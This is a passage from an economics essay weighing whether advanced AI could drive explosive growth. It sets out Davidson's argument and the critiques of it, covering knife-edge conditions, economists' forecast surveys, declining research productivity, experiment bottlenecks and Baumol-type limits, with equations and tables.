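where A is a constant, K is capital, L is labour and B is how productive each worker is. B rises with the amount of machinery per worker, and γ says how strongly. If γ is exactly 1, the equation reduces to Y = A × K, and growth is steady. But γ combines two separate effects: workers with more machines get more done, and firms that install machines learn things that other firms copy. Davidson sees no reason why the two should add up to exactly 1. He compares it to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken leg, and expecting an even match. Solow wrote that one would have to believe "in the tooth fairy" to count on such luck.

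This is a strong argument against steady growth lasting forever, but a much weaker one against it lasting until 2100. Suppose that α is one third, the number of workers is fixed, machines never wear out, and the capital stock is growing by 2% a year. If γ is 1.1, the growth rate rises to 2.5% after 150 years and reaches 30% only after about 700. If γ is 0.9, the rate falls to 1.7% after 150 years and takes 750 to halve. Changes this slow would be hard to detect among wars and recessions. So growth could have looked steady for the past 150 years without γ being exactly 1, and a value slightly above 1 would not bring explosive growth any time soon.

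Jakub Growiec, one of the reviewers, proved in 2007 that steady growth requires a knife-edge condition in a very wide class of models. But in private discussions he agreed with Davidson that such conditions are not always a problem, and helped him see why. Some have a good explanation. For example, it is reasonable to assume exactly constant returns to workers, machines and land together, because firms can copy whole factories. Others arise only because a theorist can always add an extra term to an equation. The equation for a thermostat has a knife-edge in Growiec's sense, yet thermostats reliably bring a room to a set temperature.

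Economic growth might stabilize itself. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. The smaller population then produces fewer ideas, which slows growth. Slower growth has the opposite effect. Davidson finds the mechanism coherent but doubts that it will operate this century, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling.

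Pietro Peretto proposed another in 2020. In his model, research within firms has increasing returns and would by itself make growth explode. But profits attract new firms, which spread the research more thinly, and growth settles at a steady rate. Davidson took the model seriously but thought two of its implications implausible. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, even though many industries are dominated by a few companies, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Growiec suspected a hidden knife-edge. Davidson guessed that it lay in the fixed costs of production, which the model makes exactly proportional to the quality of a firm's technology. Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if fixed costs rose with quality to the power of 0.9 instead of 1. Nobody had worked through the mathematics fully, and there may be a good reason for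 the exact value, since with any other exponent fixed costs might shrink to nothing or come to make up all of a firm's costs.

Vollrath answered that the argument is aimed at models few economists still use. The early models did need an exact value, and some made predictions that proved false. Semi-endogenous models, which Chad Jones has championed, do not need one, because growth in them rises and falls with the growth of the research workforce. Vollrath did not regard steady population growth as a knife-edge, because economists can observe it and the theory works with or without it.

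Davidson and Vollrath are closer here than they appear. Davidson also thinks that semi-endogenous models best explain recent growth. The draft Korinek read claimed broadly that knife-edges were a reason to expect growth to speed up or slow down. Davidson asked Vollrath a narrower question, whether steady economic growth could continue when population growth was expected to slow. Vollrath agreed that economic growth would probably weaken, unless AI changed its relationship to population growth. In a semi-endogenous model by Kruse-Andersen, income per head grows by an average of only 0.45% a year up to 2100, even though the model doesn't allow for slower population growth. If theory should set the default forecast, as Vollrath argued, the default may be well below the 2% annual growth of the past century.

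Korinek objected to the whole line of reasoning because every theory that predicts anything restricts what can happen. In Newton's law of gravity, for instance, the force weakens with exactly the square of distance, and nobody rejects the law because 2 is a suspiciously precise number. Korinek's test is whether a restriction is plausible and fits the evidence. This is the right test, but growth models do badly on it compared with physics, because astronomers have confirmed Newton's exponent with great precision, while economists can measure a parameter like γ only roughly. Davidson accepts that deciding which restrictions are reasonable is "more of an art than a science".

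### Looking for early signs

Korinek proposed using growth models to identify the condition that would make growth accelerate, which is increasing returns to the inputs that can accumulate, though the models cannot predict when transformative AI will arrive. Economists could then watch whether the economy is getting closer to that condition. He had in mind a slow process, under way for perhaps two centuries, in which technology has become increasingly able to replace labour. When he wrote his review, he saw no clear sign of this process in the data.

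One relevant measure is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which equals α in the simple equation for output. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 26% when α is one third, but would raise it by 52% if α were 0.6. If α were 1, it would double output, and any further improvement in technology would bring increasing returns. Davidson puts the actual share at around 0.3 over the past fifty years, with a modest recent rise.

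The economist William Nordhaus published a fuller check in 2021, using US data up to 2014. To see whether rapid progress in information technology was leading towards explosive growth, he devised seven tests based on productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five were negative. The other two showed a trend towards explosive growth, but one so slow that extending it would put explosive growth at around 2100. Nordhaus also ran three of the tests on data for information technology alone. The results were slightly more favourable, but still did not suggest explosive growth within the next few decades. He called his conclusion tentative.

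Davidson treated this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but said in the Open Philanthropy report that it barely changed his view of 2050 to 2100. Manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output, so there should be some warning, though nobody knows how much. Earlier technologies took decades to affect national statistics, and machine learning was too small a part of the economy in 2014 to show up in Nordhaus's figures. Davidson suggested that machine learning's fast growth might be the early sign, but admitted that many small industries grow quickly without ever changing overall growth.

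In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give a more recent figure for one of Nordhaus's variables, growth in US total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. They put it at just under 1% a year over the five years to 2025, about half the rate after the Second World War, so there was still no acceleration. But this is only one of seven tests, and a five-year average ending in 2025 would barely reflect the effects of a technology that most firms were only starting to use.

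### What economists forecast

Davidson relied on a long-run survey of economists that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018. The mean forecast was that world income per head would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The combined forecasts gave an 80% chance of annual growth between 0.6% and 3.5%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the respondents also expected growth to slow in the second half of the century.

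If the experts' uncertainty followed a bell curve, as Christensen and colleagues assumed, growth of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean, and so effectively impossible. But the experts gave no estimates for outcomes they thought less than 10% likely, so the probability of such extreme growth comes from the assumed bell curve, not from their answers. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The organisers warned the experts about this and gave them three practice questions, which may not have been enough.

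That survey did not cover AI, but between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists to predict US growth under different assumptions about it. They also asked AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting track records. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

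The table shows median forecasts of annual US GDP growth for 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the medians of respondents' low and high estimates. Each respondent saw a 10% chance that growth would be below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above their high estimate.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Low and high estimates if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
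| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

These forecasts are not directly comparable with those of 2018, which were for growth per person worldwide over a much longer period. Growth in total US output includes population growth, so the economists' forecast per person would be somewhat below 2.5%. Allowing for that, two surveys about eight years apart gave similar central forecasts, despite the developments in AI between them. The economists' 2.5% was above most official and private forecasts, so they were not simply ignoring AI. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2025 Clark Center poll of leading US economists also found broad agreement that AI would raise productivity and much uncertainty about how far.

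The rapid scenario is the most informative for Davidson's argument because it comes close to his condition, though it covers most tasks rather than all. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%, and economists typically saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7%. The forecasts are for at least fifteen years after AI reaches that level, so firms would have had some time to adopt it. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The AI specialists expected more growth than the economists did, but their median forecast was also far below 30%.

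The researchers invited many prominent economists to take the survey, but only two of the 69 people in the final sample came from that group. The rest were specialists in AI or in growth and technology, and the sample was younger and more European than the people invited. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference. Open Philanthropy paid for the research, and Philip Trammell, who had reviewed Davidson's draft, was one of the researchers. As in 2018, nobody asked directly about growth of 30%. When the researchers combined the respondents' ranges, they cut them off at 10% growth, although some experts had gone well above that. The survey shows that most economists do not expect explosive growth, but it does not show how many would give it a probability of, say, 5%.

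Some of the economists' reasons also depend on projecting the past. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more because none ever has. That is true, but the argument assumes that AI would leave the economy working much as it does now, which is the point in dispute. Their other reasons were more specific: new technologies have taken decades to spread, power plants and data centres take years to build, and human labour would still limit output in some sectors. Any of these could keep growth far below 30%, regardless of which growth model best fits the past.

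## Whether ideas getting harder to find would prevent explosive growth

Davidson's case depends on AI producing new ideas quickly, but he accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find. If they become much harder still, even a vast workforce of AI researchers might achieve little. Vollrath and Gaggl both thought AI could overcome this problem. Ben Jones was more doubtful, mainly because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and these take time to run.

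### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If this ratio stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other creative work by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because technology growth slowed by less than half.

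They found the same pattern in narrower fields. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in crop breeding, and at a similar rate in medical research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease.

Economists describe this with an equation for research:

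dA/dt = A^φ × X,

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount by which it improves in a year, and X is research effort. The number φ says how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is zero, a team of a given size adds the same amount to technology every year, whatever others have already discovered. A fixed amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so in percentage terms ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1. If φ is negative, the team adds less each year even in absolute terms.

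Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A = X ÷ A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if X grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which grows at (1−φ) times the rate of A. Steady growth is therefore

g_A = g_X ÷ (1−φ),

where g_X is the growth rate of research effort.

The figures for the US economy imply that φ is about −2.1. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology grew by a little over 1.6%, so each 1% improvement in technology made research about 3.1% less productive, which means 1−φ is about 3.1. For computer chips, the same calculation gives a φ of about 0.8. The number of transistors per chip grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8%, so 1−φ is only about 0.2. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, but each percentage point of progress has required far less extra effort in chips.

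### What a growing AI workforce could achieve

Vollrath accepted that research gets harder but argued that growth could still speed up. If AI does the research, research effort might grow by 20% a year rather than 2%, which should raise productivity growth about tenfold.

The formula supports him. With φ at −2.1, effort growing by 2% a year produces technology growth of about 0.65%, and effort growing by 20% produces about 6.5%. That tenfold increase would hold for any φ below 1. But φ determines how fast effort must grow to produce a particular rate of technology growth. For technology to grow by 30% a year, effort would have to grow by 93% a year if growth is continuous. With annual compounding, effort would have to rise by a factor of 1.3^3.1, or about 2.3, each year.

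The gain would also take time to arrive. If research effort began growing by 20% a year instead of 2%, technology growth would take about 11 years to get halfway to its new rate and about 22 to get nine-tenths of the way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also allows for a delay. It estimates that the number of researchers would have to grow by 40% a year for progress to eventually become ten times faster, or by about 100% a year once the delay is included.

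AI might supply that much extra effort. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that pace continued once AI matched human researchers, the number of AI researchers that could be run at the same cost would grow 18-fold in little more than a year. The human workforce in chip research took decades to grow that much. But part of the growth in effective compute comes from rising investment in hardware, which cannot grow faster than the rest of the economy for long.

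This matters because a single jump in research effort would not be enough, however large it was. If effort jumps and then stays constant, the growth rate of technology after t years is

g = g₀ ÷ (1 + 3.1 × g₀ × t),

where g₀ is the rate just after the jump. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and effort suddenly rises thirtyfold. Growth goes straight to 30%, but it halves in about 13 months and is below 3% after ten years, by which time technology has roughly doubled. A bigger jump hardly changes the end of the story, because after ten years the formula never gives more than 3.2%. Keeping growth at 30% for the whole decade would require effort to rise another 3,400-fold after the initial jump. Davidson's forecasts are for growth that lasts more than ten years, so the question is whether research effort can keep growing that fast.

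Gaggl thought that ideas getting harder to find might prevent explosive growth. He compared research to fishing ideas out of a pond that holds a large but finite number of them. Each catch makes the next harder, which would explain why growth has stayed near 2% despite all the extra researchers. He found it plausible that AI could take over research completely while people still made the products. If AI kept finding ideas at a high, constant rate, growth would exceed 2%, and he saw no reason to rule out 30%. But that rate is hard to keep up as ideas run out, because it takes extra AI researchers, and the money for them comes from output that people are still needed to produce.

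### Whether people still have to make the goods

Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out models in which machines take over research, production or both. In the first, machines do all the research but only people make goods. Output is Y = A × L, with a fixed number of workers L. Society invests a share s of output in machines, K, so the stock of machines grows at the rate

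g_K = s × L × A ÷ K.

Machines supply all the research effort, so X equals K, and technology grows at the rate

g_A = K × A^(φ−1).

Multiplying the two growth rates together removes K:

g_A × g_K = s × L × A^φ.

If φ is above zero, the right-hand side rises as technology improves, so growth accelerates and, in the model, output becomes infinite at a definite date. If φ is zero, growth is steady. If φ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and growth fades, even though machines do all the research. When φ is −2.1, each doubling of technology cuts the product of the two growth rates by 77%. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of obstacle "search limits", meaning that the search for ideas itself holds progress back.

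This version is a little too pessimistic because factories use machines as well as workers. If capital's share of income in producing goods is one third, the dividing line in their more general formula is −0.5 instead of zero. The estimate for the US economy is still far below that.

The high value of φ in chips is a better reason for hope. The model assumes that a machine always costs the same amount of output, but the cost of computing has fallen far faster than most other costs. If AI took over chip research, the same budget could buy more and more AI researchers until chips neared their physical limits. General technology might then improve rapidly for some time before growth faded. How long this could last depends on where those limits are, which can't be inferred from either value of φ.

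If machines make the goods too, as in Davidson's main argument, growth accelerates whatever the value of φ. Output is then Y = A × K, and the stock of machines grows at the rate s × A, which rises with every improvement in technology. Technology improves more slowly when research is harder, but the number of machines doing research grows exponentially, and technology never stops improving.

A low φ still causes a long delay. In the long run, technology in this model grows at s × A ÷ (2−φ), and output grows at that rate plus s × A. In the earlier example, machines yield a quarter of their value in output each year, and society invests a fifth of that output. The table shows how long output growth would then take to reach 30%, ignoring wear and tear. The last column assumes society invests half of its output instead.

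| Value of φ | Years to 30% growth, investing a fifth | Years to 30% growth, investing half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 |
| −2.1 | 65 | 16 |
| −5 | 113 | 29 |

So if AI can do everything, diminishing returns to research would not prevent explosive growth, but they could delay it until after 2100. With φ at −2.1 and a fifth of output invested, growth would reach 30% this century only if machines took over all work by about 2035. People who could earn a 25% return might well invest more than a fifth, and the last column shows the effect of doing so.

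If Gaggl's pond is finite, ideas could eventually run out. In the equation for research, they only become harder to find. If they did run out, technology would stop improving and output growth would level off at s × A. In the example, growth would reach 30% only if technology improved sixfold before then.

Davidson gives a similar answer in the Open Philanthropy report. The models he relies on already include ideas getting harder to find, and with realistic values they still produce explosive growth if AI can replace human workers. He also concludes that the long acceleration in growth probably ended because birth rates fell, not because diminishing returns became steeper. In several models, growth would have continued to accelerate through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with returns to research as poor as those economists observed.

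This is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns alone rule out explosive growth. It is much weaker if AI automates research long before it can build houses or care for patients. It also relies on the assumption, which Ben Jones challenged, that more machines always mean more research.

### Research that has to wait for experiments

Jones's argument in his review of the report runs as follows:

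1. Infinitely many theories fit any given set of facts, so thought alone cannot pick out the right one.
2. To choose between theories, researchers need new facts, which often come from experiments.
3. Experiments take time, however quickly researchers think.
4. If AI makes thinking fast and cheap, experiments will set the pace of progress.

Jones's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva. If an AI system needed a bigger one to test its theories, he wrote, "we would have to wait quite a while for the result". A million more AI researchers would not shorten the wait much.

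The third step is open to challenge. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run many at once, or replace some with computer simulations. But they would still have to run some experiments in sequence, because the result of one determines what to try next. If experiments take up half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. For a tenfold speedup, experiments could take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

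Four years later, Jones turned this argument into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A number θ measures how much a task done poorly holds back the rest. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of all the tasks' results, an average that gives most weight to low values. The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is only 2.

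People account for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, and equipment, materials and buildings for the other third. With θ at −1, and with machines infinitely good at every task they perform, the model gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ (⅔ × share of human tasks that remain)².

| What machines can do | Initial speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks, infinitely well | 1.44 times |
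| All of today's machine tasks, infinitely well | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus nine-tenths of human tasks | 225 times |

The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of what human researchers do. If they take over nearly all of it, the model allows enormous gains. Jones's framework is thus less pessimistic than his general conclusion, which depends on his judgment that many research tasks will be hard to automate.

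The gains also depend heavily on θ. Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But they estimated it from differences between human collaborators, and AI may combine with researchers differently. Jones also argues that although statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, economics has not obviously advanced much faster. He reports that the economist Bronwyn Hall found something similar in particle physics, where computers hugely improved important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. These examples are persuasive evidence about tools that do one thing well, but weaker evidence about a system that could do most of what a researcher does.

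These speed-ups are also only initial. Jones notes that when φ is below 1, a burst of AI progress will raise growth more at first than later. With φ at −2.1, growth falls sharply after the initial jump. If research sped up 225 times from 1% technology growth and effort then stayed constant, technology would improve about fourfold in ten years, compared with nearly fourteenfold at a steady 30% a year. So even the most favourable case in the table would not sustain explosive growth unless research effort also kept growing.

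Jones adds that AI could matter greatly without causing explosive growth. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

Others expect experiments to slow research less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges the limits set by experiments, physical labour and capital, but judges them unlikely to prevent a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which is roughly the pace that explosive growth implies. *From AGI to ASI* is more cautious. It says that a supply of AI researchers would help only with the thinking part of research, and leaves open whether more computing power would speed up experiments, since this varies by field. It also reasonably calls it a strong assumption that millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect, but Jones claims only that the effect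 would fall short of a tenfold acceleration.

Davidson listed physical experiments among the bottlenecks that growth models ignore. He thought it less than 50% likely that any such bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but admitted in the Open Philanthropy report that he had spent very little time on the question. His main reasons were that removing bottlenecks would bring huge rewards and that a single country could be enough to start the process, but neither would make a clinical trial or a collider quick to complete.

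The time experiments take is a more serious objection to explosive growth by 2100 than to explosive growth at some point. In the model with automated production, suppose experiments limit technological improvement to 2% a year, however many AI researchers there are. Output then grows by 2% plus s × A, the growth rate of machines, and this growth still accelerates because machines multiply faster as technology improves. If machines start out growing by 5% a year, output growth would take 86 years to reach 30%. It would take 32 years if experiments allowed technology to improve by 5% a year.

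### The burden of knowledge

Ben Jones also has an explanation for why human research has become less productive, and it may not apply to AI. In a 2009 paper he argued that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier, which he calls the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors were obtaining their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown.

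People respond by specialising, which makes it harder for them to change direction. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) described research finding that the further scientists and inventors moved from their previous work, the less likely their next paper or patent was to have a large impact. This penalty has become steeper since the 1970s. Aircraft show how far specialisation has gone. The Wright brothers designed theirs as a pair, while designing and manufacturing a jet engine now draws on about 30 doctoral fields.

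An AI system that has read most of what people have written does not need decades of study to combine ideas from distant fields. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the decline in research productivity, φ could be higher for AI researchers than the −2.1 estimated from human ones. But part of the decline may have occurred because people made the easier discoveries first, a problem AI would face too. The estimate of φ combines the two causes, so it is a doubtful guide to AI research, though it is probably too pessimistic.

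### What AI had done for research by 2026

In 2021 Jones wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions, and that big advances of a different kind seemed necessary. That view was reasonable at the time but is now out of date. In his April 2026 talk, Jones said that AI was showing "rather remarkable creativity" in some fields, and he now uses it for work he might once have given to a research assistant. By then, his case against a radical acceleration rested on the other tasks in research, above all experiments.

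His model predicts the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software. A small example comes from the growth models themselves. The general formula that puts the dividing line for φ at −0.5 comes from a result about economies in which machines do only some of the work. Chad Jones records, in notes on a copy of the paper by Aghion and colleagues, that the last step of the published proof was wrong. Philip Trammell, one of Davidson's reviewers, spotted the mistake and supplied a correct proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then produced another, which Chad Jones calls elegant. This proof was modest compared with the long-open problems that AI systems had settled by the end of 2026. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify such work without a laboratory.

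Experimental science has moved more slowly from prediction to use. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers won a share of a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. The company's GNoME system proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Both systems work much faster than people could. But predicting a protein's shape is an early step in designing a drug. Researchers must still find a compound that works, then test it in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help, but not to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster.

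AlphaFold has nevertheless changed what scientists study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein (2026), which found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those whose structures were already known. This is evidence that AI can open up neglected areas. It does not yet show that new treatments are arriving faster, an effect that would take years to appear.

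More research output also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who describe a "production-progress gap" in which the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have levelled off. They think AI is likely to widen this gap if it speeds up writing papers without removing the obstacles to discovery. This is a danger in fields where publishing is easier than making discoveries, but less so in mathematics, where a correct proof of an open problem is progress.

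The record so far therefore fits Jones's distinction between fields quite well. It is less clear how much the gains in mathematics and software will help the economy. Faster progress in software could improve AI itself, which could then plan experiments better or control the robots that carry them out. Machines could then take over laboratory tasks that now look like fixed obstacles, and in Jones's model the speed-up would grow sharply as the last human tasks were automated.

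### When research effort is not the main constraint

Trammell thinks discussions of AI and growth have relied too much on Chad Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which the supply of research effort limits growth. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, he described other models in which automating research would do less for growth. He still considers Jones's model closer to the truth if one has to choose.

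In one alternative, the main constraint is the reward for innovation. A firm invests in a new product only if it expects to profit from it for a while before a rival produces something better. If innovations come too quickly, no firm can recover its costs, and investment falls. Trammell sees a hint of this in the market for AI models, where companies spend heavily to gain a lead that competitors soon erase. Economic models of this kind usually treat research as something firms buy, so taken literally they imply that automating it changes nothing. He regards that conclusion as too extreme. Governments could also pay for research that firms no longer find profitable, as they already do for much of basic science.

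This view also suggests another explanation for the decline in research productivity. Trammell mentions work by the economist James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that ideas have not really become harder to find. They say a growing share of research helps one firm take customers from another and adds little to total output. For example, a company might spend billions to make its service slightly better than a competitor's. Measured research effort would rise without faster growth, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find. If Bessen is right, φ is higher than −2.1, but AI researchers working for competing firms might waste much of their effort in the same way.

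In a second family of models, which work much like Peretto's, firms develop more kinds of goods as the population rises, so total research effort grows without raising the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tried to test this by studying single products, and found that research productivity fell there too. The test is not decisive, because firms may switch to a new product once the old one becomes hard to improve.

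Trammell found that nearly all the models in this family imply that an economy could quickly produce unlimited output by making fewer kinds of goods and concentrating its research on those that remained. It is hard to believe that every country and company has overlooked this opportunity. The one model he found that avoids this result assumes severely diminishing returns to putting more researchers on the same product. In the extreme case, each product can improve only at some maximum rate. After full automation, output growth would still rise, but only gradually, as it does when experiments limit the speed of research.

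He thinks Chad Jones's model has the same weakness. In that model, technology can improve at any speed if the number of researchers increases enough. But if a company kept adding engineers to speed up an assembly line, there would be a limit to how much they could improve it in five minutes. Beyond some point, extra researchers get in each other's way or wait for one another's results. This casts doubt on any forecast that derives a growth rate by multiplying the number of AI researchers by a million.

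The ceiling might rise, though. People work together inefficiently partly because they can share only a little of what they know, and only slowly. Writing and the internet eased this limit, and Trammell suggests that AI could ease it much further. A company that now hires four people who each understand part of a project might instead run one system four times as large that understands all of it. A model based on human teams would then underestimate what the extra research effort could achieve.

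## How slow-improving tasks and products could hold back the whole economy

Experiments can limit the speed of research however fast researchers think, and tasks that are slow to improve may limit the whole economy in a similar way. AI might write software and give legal advice at almost no cost while houses still took months to build. People tend to spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, so the things that are hard to improve gradually come to determine the overall growth rate. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Ben Jones thought this effect alone was enough to prevent a large surge in growth. Vollrath reached much the same conclusion by thinking about what people buy.

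### Corn and computers

Ben Jones's first example is farming. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester set a record by bringing in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Machines like this have made corn far cheaper. Agriculture's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent, so any further improvement in harvesting affects a very small part of what people spend.

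Computing is the more important example because it is useful almost everywhere. The number of calculations a dollar can buy has grown by more than 30% a year, so one part of the economy has long been improving at the rate Davidson calls explosive. Yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed, and people pay as much as ever to generate electricity, travel across town, repair a window or treat a broken leg.

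Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measured how much of US business income goes to computers and related equipment. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as its price collapsed. But the figures predate most of the recent boom in data centres.

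The slowdown in productivity is weaker evidence. Without computers, growth might have been even slower, especially if ideas were getting harder to find. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones allows that past inventions such as electricity and the internet may have kept growth at 2%. If so, computing contributed a great deal, and AI might do the same without making growth accelerate.

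Ben Jones's argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.
2. When some tasks improve quickly, their prices fall, spending moves to the others, and the slow ones increasingly determine growth.
3. AI will perform a widening range of tasks but probably not all of them.
4. Even where AI takes over a task, adding more machines may not produce much more of what people want.
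5. The tasks that AI cannot do or cannot scale up will therefore keep growth slow, even if AI is superb at everything else.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

How strong this argument is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or product can replace another. If σ is zero, people need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is between zero and 1, they are complements, so when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and people spend more in total on the one that became cheaper.

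With σ at 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, like progress in Ben Jones's model of research, so making one of two equally important tasks infinitely productive only doubles it. Chad Jones and Tonetti derive the general rule:

output gain = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of total spending that went to the automated tasks beforehand. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

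The rule assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the economy becomes. It also assumes that markets are competitive, so payments reflect what each task contributes. Finally, it assumes that the output of the remaining tasks doesn't change, which means that nobody moves into them from the automated ones, invests more in them or invents a way around them.

Ben Jones told Davidson that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. He cited "the usual bottleneck parameter" without giving its value, but a 50% rise implies a σ of about 0.37. Davidson replied that a standard value was two-thirds, which would make output four times as large. Growing at 30% a year, an economy would reach Jones's ceiling in about 1.5 years and Davidson's in 5.3.

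The results in the table depend heavily on σ. The last column gives the share of spending that AI would have to automate, with infinite productivity, to allow ten years of 30% growth.

| σ | Output if AI automates half | How long 30% growth could last | Output if AI automates 95% | Share needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 8 months | 2.1 times | 99.997% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 14 months | 3.6 times | 99.8% |
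| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 5.8 times | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.6 years | 20 times | 93% |
| Two-thirds | 4 times | 5.3 years | 400 times | 73% |

Automating half the economy does not produce ten years of explosive growth at any of these values of σ. Automating three-quarters would be enough with σ at two-thirds, but with σ at 0.3, nearly all of the economy would have to be automated.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by Chad Jones (not Davidson's reviewer Ben Jones), gives a ceiling at the low end of this range. It calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of all inputs, according to a summary in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The blog does not state σ, but this gain implies a value of about 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*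 (2026) reports the same value from the paper by Chad Jones and Tonetti.

The 19% could also have come from a different calculation. In their March 2026 draft, Chad Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and treat cognitive work as half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. They put the gain at 18%, but their formula gives 19%. Because both calculations give 19%, the figure alone doesn't show which value of σ was used. In either case, 30% growth would use up the gain in eight months.

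All these ceilings are probably too low, because workers would not stay in tasks that no longer needed them. If every worker and machine in the automated half could move to the other half and be equally useful there, output would double again. Ben Jones's ceiling would rise to threefold and Davidson's to eightfold, enough for 4.2 and 7.9 years of 30% growth. Ben Jones's later formula for speeding up research includes this kind of gain, which is one reason its results look higher. The real gain would be smaller, though, because a software engineer, for example, cannot quickly become a nurse.

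### The evidence on substitution

Most estimates of σ concern how easily machines and workers replace each other. Chad Jones and Tonetti cite a survey by Gechert and colleagues that found an average of 0.3. A study by Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7, and one by Young found about 0.4 to 0.5. Davidson's two-thirds is near the top of this range.

It may also be too high because the estimates combine two responses to cheaper machines. Firms use more machines in the tasks that machines already do, and they switch some tasks from workers to machines. The ceiling depends only on how well tasks replace one another, so Chad Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit on the σ in their formula. On this evidence, Ben Jones's implied 0.37 is the more defensible value.

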